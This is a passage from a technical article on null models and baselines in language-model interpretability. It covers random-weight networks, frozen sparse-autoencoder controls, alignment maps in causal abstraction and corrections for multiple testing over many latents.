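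The feature directions are now the columns of WD, but z is unchanged. An SAE can search for the new directions just as it would have searched for the old ones.

Real layers combine matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with a nonlinear step. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct sparse data than Gaussian noise. Afterwards the difference was small, which suggests that random networks create sparsity as well as preserve what is already in the data. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Sparsity created from noise might help an SAE reconstruct activations, but it would give a judge nothing to describe, so the high auto-interpretability scores probably depend mostly on the text.

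Dictionary size may also help explain why the gap closed in larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the smallest model had 32,768 latents, too few for one per token, while those for the largest had 262,144, or about five per token. But Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents eightfold on a 160-million-parameter model and their findings held, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation.

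### How widely a latent's activity spreads

If random networks score well because their latents detect single tokens, a measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to should separate them from trained ones. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each latent's activity:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on one vocabulary token, measured over the texts that activate the latent most. A latent active only on "serendipitous" has an entropy of 0, and one active equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

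In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise-input control had high entropy throughout because its latents had no consistent connection with any token.

| Network | Auto-interpretability score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
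| Randomised | About as high in the largest model | Low |
| Noise-input control | Near chance | High |

A researcher could count the latents that have both a high score and high entropy. Such latents should be common only in the trained model. Neither measure is enough by itself, because the randomised networks have high scores and the control has high entropy.

Entropy is a rough guide to abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that responds to "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context. A latent that responds to "dog", "Dog" and "DOG" has a higher entropy but may represent only a word. A researcher could detect the first kind of latent by checking whether it distinguishes between occurrences of the same token.

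### One-layer and chess models

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random networks. In one, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This is consistent with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models, so the scores may be informative for small models even though they fail for large ones.

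In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned from records of chess games. These SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure than SAEs trained on random transformers. Heap and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language correspond to rare words. The difference may also come from how success was measured. The position on a chessboard depends on every move so far, so a latent that only detects the latest move carries little information about it. If the measure does contribute to the difference, tasks whose answers depend on a long context would separate trained from random language models better than descriptions of latents do.

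### What similar scores mean

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find only trivial features. Suppose all the latents in one SAE detect single words, while in a second SAE, half detect single words and half detect abstract properties such as sarcasm. If a judge can describe both kinds of latent equally well, the two SAEs get the same average score. The equal scores are a reason not to use that average as evidence of learned features, but they don't show that those features are missing.

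Descriptions of latents in a random network can still be accurate. The network computes something, and "active on the word 'serendipitous'" may correctly describe part of that computation. Random networks can also be useful. Adebayo and colleagues point to work in which untrained image networks removed noise from a picture after being fitted only to the damaged picture itself. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which transformers learned to carry out algorithms when only their embeddings were trained. An accurate description of a latent is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the thing described.

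### Matching a random network to an algorithm

Interventions test what activations do as well as what they contain, so they might seem to solve this problem. In causal abstraction, researchers match an algorithm's variables to parts of a network's activations to test whether the network carries out that algorithm.

In the indirect-object task, the correct completion of the sentence about Mary and John is "Mary". A simple algorithm for the task records whether the giver was the first or second person named, then answers with the other person's name. To test whether a network does the same, the researcher takes the part of its activations that may store the giver's position and replaces it with the same part from a sentence in which the first person named was the giver. If the network uses that part as the algorithm would, its answer should change to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy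 is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, an invertible function (normally restricted to rotations) that rearranges the activations to put the variable in one place. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

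Roughly, if different inputs always produce different activations, the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can then look up the algorithm's output for that input and set the activations so that the later layers produce it, which means the algorithm is in the map and the network only has to pass on the result.

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that the maps worked on them. On the indirect-object task, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on random Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every checkpoint. Rotations were that accurate only in the fully trained model.

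Flexible maps have limits in practice. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. On a different task, in which a small network gave yes-or-no answers, one of the three algorithms they tried stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy even with a nonlinear map.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Comparisons with random networks can show when a result is uninformative, although they can't settle that question. A researcher could fit each type of map to the trained network and several random ones, then report the difference in accuracy. On the indirect-object task, the difference would be about zero for the eight-layer map and large for rotations, so high accuracy with a rotation is better evidence that the network learned something relevant.

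### Replies, and a problem with linear maps

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects implement all sorts of computations if "implement" is defined loosely enough. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

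Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child has learned to judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If we explain this by a general algorithm, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces in the pictures. A map that fails on new names doesn't meet this standard. They think linear maps may be more likely to meet it, because a variable that the network uses should carry over to new inputs. This is a reason to test every map, linear or not, on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

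Even a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Suppose one direction in the activations records gender, with a value of −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and no later part of the network uses it. Another direction controls the verb, with a value of −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so both start at −1 on the verb direction.

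If the map picks out an axis halfway between the two directions, swapping the value on this axis from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves the activations by 2 along both directions. The verb coordinate goes from −1 to +1, and the network predicts a plural verb. The map therefore makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

Sutter and colleagues found such a "parasite feature" in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to carry the 1 when the model added two-digit numbers. Erasing its two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while erasing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. The feature therefore contributes little to the model's accuracy, unless other components compensated for its loss.

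A random-weight control might not catch a parasite feature. Such a feature needs a direction that controls the output, and training may create directions that control it much more cleanly than any in a random network. The trained network could then outperform every random one even though the feature is spurious. A better null would keep the trained network and fit the same kind of map to made-up rules, such as the one linking gender to verbs. If the made-up rules reach about the same accuracy as the proposed algorithm, that accuracy is not evidence for the algorithm. The nonsense categories of unrelated objects served the same purpose for claims about orthogonal concepts.

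### Null models and neutral models

A transformer with random weights still processes real text through every layer, whereas shuffling a species table doesn't simulate how species arrive or die out.

*Null versus neutral models* (Gotelli and McGill, 2006) distinguishes null models from neutral models, which simulate a process. In the best-known neutral model in ecology, every individual has the same chances of reproducing, dying, migrating and founding a new species, whatever its species, so communities change only by chance.

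Such a process can produce patterns that look meaningful. When the ecologist Werner Ulrich simulated neutral communities without competition and tested them with ordinary null models, species still appeared to avoid each other. The average effect size was only about 0.5, compared with more than 2.6 in the 96 published tables that Gotelli and McCabe had collected. The size of the effect was therefore more informative than its presence. Similarly, the high scores of random transformers show how much interpretability to expect without learning, and it is more useful to measure how far a trained model exceeds that level.

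Gotelli and McGill also warn that a poor fit to a neutral model can have more than one explanation, because the model removes the differences between species as well as their interactions. A null model that keeps each species' total preserves many of those differences, so a significant result points to how the species are arranged. A fully random network, like a neutral model, removes a lot at once. It lacks everything the trained network learned, from word frequencies to grammar, and if the trained network does better, any of these could be the reason. Keeping the trained embeddings, as Méloux and colleagues did with place names, narrows the possible explanations to the other layers.

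Ecologists can rarely measure migration or speciation rates, so they often choose values that fit the data, which makes a false neutral model hard to reject. Neural networks suit neutral models better in this respect, because researchers know exactly how the weights were initialised and can often download the weights from step 0. But a step-0 network has not been trained, so it has no counterpart to the random change in a neutral community.

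### A reference point for training

That omission affects what a comparison with random weights can test. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Parra then measured how well each model's activations predicted the brain activity of people reading or hearing English.

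On one set of 243 sentences, the predictions of three random networks had an average correlation of 0.064 with the brain recordings. Models trained on code averaged 0.069, and those trained on stories averaged 0.122. Almost all of the code models' correlation was present without training, so the 0.069 alone does not show that learning to program makes a network more like a brain.

A permutation test needs the trained network to be exchangeable with the random ones, and it generally isn't, because any training changes a network in many ways. In the first layer, the random networks' activations occupied about 83 effective dimensions, while the trained models' activations occupied fewer than 4, whatever the models were trained on. A p-value from random networks can still test whether training changed a particular score. But a significant result doesn't show that learning language caused the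 change, since something as general as the drop in dimensions could have caused it.

Using only a few random networks also weakens the statistical test. All five of Parra's story-trained models beat all three random networks, but there are only 56 ways to label three of the eight models as random. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/56, or 0.036, and no comparison with random weights remained significant after correction for the study's 12 tests.

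Parra instead mainly compared models trained on stories with models trained on code. The two groups share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training procedure. The difference of 0.053 on the 243 sentences was significant after correction. A similar difference on one of the three other benchmarks was also significant, but the remaining two showed no significant advantage for English. The groups aren't perfectly matched, because training covered the Python files almost seven times but only about a third of the assembly code.

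The same design could help with SAEs. A researcher could train one language model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then train an SAE on each. Both models would learn which words are common and which occur together, and both would undergo the general changes that training brings. Latents that score well and respond to many different tokens only in the first model would be good candidates for features that depend on word order. A comparison with random weights can't single out such features.

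## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Training SAEs on random networks shows how well an SAE can score when the network has learned nothing. The opposite control keeps the trained network and limits what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of SAEs at random values and found that these SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests. They conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The strength of that conclusion depends on how much each partly frozen SAE could still learn.

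### What each baseline freezes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into latent activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most latents to zero. Each latent has a row of W_enc, which determines what it responds to, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Ordinary training adjusts both matrices and both biases (the b terms) so that x̂ is close to x while few latents are active.

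| Baseline | Random and fixed | Still learned |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds | Encoder, biases, thresholds |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent responds to | Decoder, biases, thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of the direction each latent adds | The rest of that direction, encoder, biases, thresholds |

In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If a training step lowers the similarity below 0.8, the program moves the direction back.

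### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so every feature could have had its own latent. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.33 with a given feature, so recovery by chance is practically impossible.

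When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. The other three designs recovered almost none of them, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 features. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, did no better.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

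Those low percentages are less bad than they sound. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8 per cent of features therefore account for about 55 per cent of the occasions on which a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE can explain much of the variance by learning only the common features.

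The result with equal frequencies is more damaging. No small group of features dominates the variance in that case, yet SAEs explained two-thirds of it while finding almost none of the right directions. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK did not have this advantage in their tests on a real language model, where its frozen versions also scored close to the trained one.

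The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in text, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose features have hierarchies and correlations. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent ranged from 0.31 for Matryoshka to 0.64 for TopK. Variance explained ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 and put the four designs in the same order. Reconstruction may therefore still help to rank SAEs, even though high variance explained doesn't mean that an SAE has found most of the features.

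### Tests on Gemma and Llama

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and compared the frozen and ordinary versions on four measures:

- Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.
- The auto-interpretability score is here a language model's accuracy in judging, from a latent's description, which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
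- Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing again scores 0.5. A variant uses the five best latents.
- Causal editing, from a benchmark called RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target with success at preserving the rest.

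These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Auto-interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
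| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which was poor at causal editing, and the 0.73 for causal editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing.

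The causal editing scores also need a different zero point. An edit that does nothing changes no target and preserves everything else, so it should score about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the trained BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53, so the baselines came close to them only because no SAE could edit the model well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also treats layer 12 as the informative case.

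Even at layer 12, where the scores are 0.728 and 0.720, the difference is estimated imprecisely. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the scores varied so much between seeds that a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to +0.11. Failing to find a difference with so few runs could easily be a Type II error. To show that two SAEs perform equally well, a researcher should state beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible, then train enough SAEs to rule out a larger one.

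The best evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion comes from one-latent probing. With JumpReLU on layer 12, a completely frozen decoder scored 0.702 and the trained SAE 0.704. The gap was wider with five latents, where the frozen versions scored at most 0.79 and the trained SAE 0.84. It was also wider on the later Gemma layer, where the one-latent scores were 0.73 frozen and 0.81 trained.

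### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction still leaves a soft-frozen latent a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A unit vector at a cosine of exactly 0.8 has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to the starting direction, and that component can point in any perpendicular direction. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

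Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen latents can't represent the true features. They calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random starting directions having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that no single latent can point exactly along the feature, but several latents can add up to a close approximation. Suppose ten latents are equally active and the learned part of each points along the same feature. The learned parts each have length 0.6, so they add up to 10 × 0.6 = 6. The random parts each have length 0.8, but they point in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving about 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5. The sum of the ten latents has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

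Tightening the limit shows how much this freedom matters. The table combines Korznikov and colleagues' results for different limits with those for a completely frozen decoder. All of these decoders started from uniform random directions.

| Lowest cosine allowed | Free component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
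| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | Up to 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The soft-frozen decoder is better described as a lightly constrained SAE than as a null model. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall as the cosine similarity threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the largest change comes between 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, a free component of only 0.31 raises the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.69 and recovers about three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage in causal editing.

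It is still useful for studying how far decoder directions must move during training. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 0.82 of the variance after a tenth of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while the cosines between its decoder directions and their starting directions were still mostly near 0.8. They call this "lazy training", because small adjustments to random directions account for most of the variance explained. But by then a typical direction had a component perpendicular to its starting direction of about 0.6 times its length, so training had already changed it a good deal.

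### Matching the frozen part to the score

The fully frozen versions are closer to true nulls, but they also keep learned parts, as Shi and colleagues point out in their survey. Whether this matters depends on whether a score uses the SAE's encoder or its decoder.

Probing and auto-interpretability scores depend only on the latent activations z, which the encoder computes. Freezing the decoder affects these scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns in training. The encoder can still learn a row that responds to French text, even if the latent then adds a random direction to the reconstruction. That latent would deserve a good score because it detects French. The frozen-decoder SAE's probing score of 0.692 therefore shows that an SAE doesn't need learned decoder directions to detect concepts, but it doesn't show that random latents detect them.

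For claims about what latents detect, the frozen encoder is the better control. It scored 0.638 in probing, achieving about 62 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Random directions score this well partly because the test uses the best of tens of thousands of latents, some of which will correlate with the concept by chance. The activations also come from a trained model, so a random direction may pick up a mixture of real features. In auto-interpretability, about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE's average was 0.90. Auto-interpretability is therefore sensitive to learning in the encoder, although the headline comparison suggests otherwise.

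Causal editing uses the decoder as well as the encoder, because the decoder maps the edited latents back into the residual stream. This may be why freezing the decoder harmed editing more than freezing the encoder did.

### Uniform and covariance-matched directions

Korznikov and colleagues tried both uniform and covariance-matched random directions. The choice had a large effect on the variance explained by BatchTopK.

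| SAE | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.404 | 0.268 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.426 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.562 | 0.424 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.523 | 0.408 |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.887 | 0.805 |

The uniform frozen decoder does about as well as it would on pure noise. For any vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the 160 best-aligned of 73,728 random directions have cosines of about 0.065 with it. Together they can explain about 41 per cent of its variance, even if the vector has no structure. The same calculation for Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, gives about 30 per cent. The first 30 or 40 per cent of variance explained by an SAE with this many latents should therefore not count in its favour.

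Matching the covariance helps the decoder because its directions then point where activations vary most. It makes the encoder worse, probably because many latents respond to the same few dominant axes, much as a few large dimensions saturated the covariance-matched nulls in Qwen. With the frozen decoder, covariance matching changed causal editing scores only slightly, by less than 0.01 at all three sites.

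The more closely matched distribution is not always harder to beat. Korznikov and colleagues recommend covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the other two baselines, because these generally did best. A researcher also has to check that the baseline trained properly, since beating a failed one would mean nothing. The covariance-matched JumpReLU decoder on Llama evidently failed to train, because it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 in probing with every seed.

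### Tests that separate trained from frozen SAEs

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) had earlier used frozen decoders on a narrower task, testing SAEs for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It measured how well changing a few latents could switch a property of the sentence, such as which name comes first. SAEs trained on sentences from the task did much better than versions with frozen decoders. But the frozen versions did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text. With those ordinary SAEs, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more latents. The success of the task-trained SAEs is therefore only limited reassurance about most published SAEs, which are trained on general text.

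*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether two SAEs with different seeds learn the same thing, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li separately ablated a latent in one SAE and its closest counterpart in the other, then compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size, but none passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

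The frozen decoder had almost no chance of meeting Li's standard. At the ablation layer, two latents can meet it only if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least √0.75 ≈ 0.87. Among 6,144 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Later layers could cancel the difference, but Li found that agreement at the ablation layer predicted the final result for at least 98.7 per cent of pairs.

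A soft-frozen decoder would probably fail too. Even if two latents learned the same free component, their different random parts would limit the cosine between them to about 0.6² = 0.36. Li's test can therefore detect a kind of learning that the four standard measures miss. It shows that some learned latents have reproducible effects, but it doesn't show that their descriptions are right.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also compares SAEs across seeds, and reports every similarity score against the score for random dictionaries. After short training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

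Some interpretability scores also distinguish trained from random SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts fell sharply for both controls. Another score, MS, barely changed on either of two image collections. An untrained SAE is a weaker control than a frozen one because none of its parts has adapted to the data. A score that is about the same for untrained and trained SAEs is therefore of little use as evidence of learning.

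### How large the advantage should be

Korznikov and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train all three baselines on the same data and compare the design with them on every measure used to support it, with several seeds where possible. They don't say how far the design should outperform the baselines, but the difference should at least exceed the measurement noise.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) estimated part of this noise by running each test five times on the same SAE. A difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 for auto-interpretability, 0.035 for one-latent probing and 0.004 for the RAVEL editing score. These thresholds are minimums because retraining the SAE adds more variation. The ordinary SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across Korznikov and colleagues' three training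 seeds, compared with 0.001 across Chanin's repeated tests of a single SAE.

Three seeds of each kind are also too few for a strong permutation test. Even if all three trained SAEs scored higher than all three frozen ones, the one-sided p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. With five seeds of each, it could be as low as 1/252.

Reliably beating a frozen baseline is not evidence of better features if the measure tracks feature quality poorly. Chanin tested several measures on artificial data with known features. Probing with 16 latents was over 99 per cent accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between their latents and the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. Two other common measures, which test whether ablating a few latents removes one concept without damaging others, could get worse as an SAE trained. On one of them, a perfect dictionary scored below 11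 of the 35 trained SAEs.

An SAE's score is easier to interpret alongside a floor and a ceiling. Shi and colleagues report in their survey that, in the chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single latents identified properties of the board. SAEs on a random network scored 0.11, and probes trained directly on the properties scored 0.98. The SAEs' score was therefore about 43 per cent of the way from the random network's score to the probes' score. A frozen encoder could similarly provide the floor for claims about the SAE rather than the network.

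These comparisons average over a dictionary, but researchers usually want to make a claim about a particular latent, and the frozen encoder can help with that too. About 30 per cent of its latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, so a trained latent that scores 0.7 has a p-value of about 0.3, which is no evidence that its encoder direction was learned. The researcher could raise the threshold until few frozen latents pass. If 60 per cent of trained latents and 6 per cent of frozen ones passed, up to about a tenth of the passing trained latents could have passed without a learned encoder direction. The two groups should have similar firing rates, because a latent that is active on one rare word may be easier to describe than one active on many words.

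## Shuffled labels, and what a feature is said to mean

A frozen encoder shows how well random latents score, but researchers often make a more specific claim about a latent, such as that it represents French text or negative sentiment. They usually support this claim with an association between the latent's activity and the concept. They label texts by whether the concept applies, measure how well each latent's activity separates the two groups, and report the latent that separates them best.

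The natural null model shuffles the labels. For a single latent chosen in advance, an ordinary randomisation test is enough. But the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma have 73,728 latents. Even if none of them is related to the concept, about 3,700 will pass a test at the 0.05 level, and some of those will probably look convincing.

### The best of many latents

Dividing 0.05 by 73,728 gives a threshold of about 0.0000007, and a Monte Carlo p-value that low takes about 1.5 million shuffles. A method that needs less computation compares the best latent with the best latents from shuffled data.

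1. Score every latent with the real labels and note the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels, score every latent again, and note the highest score, whichever latent it belongs to.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Compute the p-value of the real maximum from the 999 null maxima with the usual formula.

Suppose the scores are standardised effect sizes, and the scores of unrelated latents are independent and normally distributed. The highest of 73,728 such scores is typically about 4.3, and it exceeds 4.8 only 5 per cent of the time. Taken alone, a latent with a score of 4 has a p-value of 0.00003, but two or three latents would score at least that high by chance.

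Shuffling the labels leaves the correlations between latents intact, so ten near-identical latents count as roughly one test. The scores need a common scale, or the noisiest latents will produce the highest score in most shuffles. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in genetic sequences, deals with this by converting each feature's score to a p-value within every shuffle and recording the lowest p-value instead of the highest score.

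The null must also repeat every choice the researcher made. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, gives each latent its best score over nine activation thresholds. If the nine scores were independent, an unrelated latent would pass a 5 per cent test at least once 37 per cent of the time. The scores overlap, so the real figure is lower, but a null that used only one threshold would still be too easy to beat. Li and colleagues followed the same rule when they reran a circuit search on relabelled data.

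*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) tested models trained on repeated measurements of the same people and found that repeating the selection step in every permutation raised the null's 95th percentile from 0.676 to 0.715. The p-value stayed at 0.042, the lowest value possible with 23 permutations, so the test could not have detected a drop in significance from a smaller p-value to 0.042.

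The best score in a large search is usually too high, even when it is significant, because chance tends to have raised it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared 1,089 locations in a language model to find where the model best represents demographic identity. In addition to using a null distribution of the maximum, the paper selected the location on three prompt templates and took its headline figures from a fourth, held-out template.

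Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, 20 open-ended questions about its interests and 20 practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, and collected 100 answers to each. For each of about 32,000 latents, they compared the average activation in open-ended answers that used words such as "consciousness" with the average in the practical answers. The largest difference across all latents was 31.55. When they randomly regrouped the answers 200 times, the largest difference in each regrouping averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

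They studied a different latent most closely, the one that ranked first on another score. Its difference was 11.87, which still seems to pass, because 95 per cent of the null maxima lay between 0.60 and 3.34.

However, the null treats 100 answers to the same question as independent. Shuffling the labels of individual answers puts about half of the soup recipes in each group, so a latent for tomatoes hardly differs between the groups. Shuffling the labels by whole question would put all the soup recipes in one group, and the null maxima would be higher. A difference of 31.55 might well still exceed them, but the p-value of 0.005 doesn't establish that.

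### False discovery rates

Testing against the null distribution of the maximum limits the chance of even one false finding, which is stricter than necessary for a list of candidates that a researcher plans to study further. For such a list, it is often enough to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones.

The standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank k for which

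p-value at rank k ≤ k × q / m

where m is the number of tests and q is the FDR the researcher will tolerate. It then accepts the k latents with the lowest p-values. With 73,728 latents and q = 0.10, it accepts 400 latents if the 400th p-value is at most 0.00054. Chance alone would produce about 40 p-values that low, which is a tenth of 400. About 1,850 shuffles can give p-values of this size, instead of 1.5 million. The level of q is a convention, as *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, notes in choosing 0.10.

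The guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, and SAE latents may not fit either case. *SeqMaestro* therefore reports several corrections. One of them estimates the share of false findings by dividing the average number of features that pass with shuffled labels by the number that pass with the real ones. Correlations between features don't bias that average, although they can make the number of chance findings in any one dataset vary widely around it.

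An FDR of 10 per cent applies to the list as a whole. Latents near the cut-off are more likely to be false positives than those at the top, so a researcher can't pick one latent from the list and assume it has a 90 per cent chance of being real. A claim about one latent needs the stricter test, or a new test of that latent on fresh text.

### Control tasks

A probe or latent can also beat shuffled labels for uninteresting reasons. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe trained to read parts of speech from a model's activations can do well by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article. High accuracy is then weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

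Ordinary shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe can memorise labels for individual words. It might label "dog" a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so the probe has no consistent labels to memorise and falls to chance on held-out text. A control task instead gives every word in the vocabulary one random label and keeps it throughout, so "dog" might belong to class 17 wherever it appears. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

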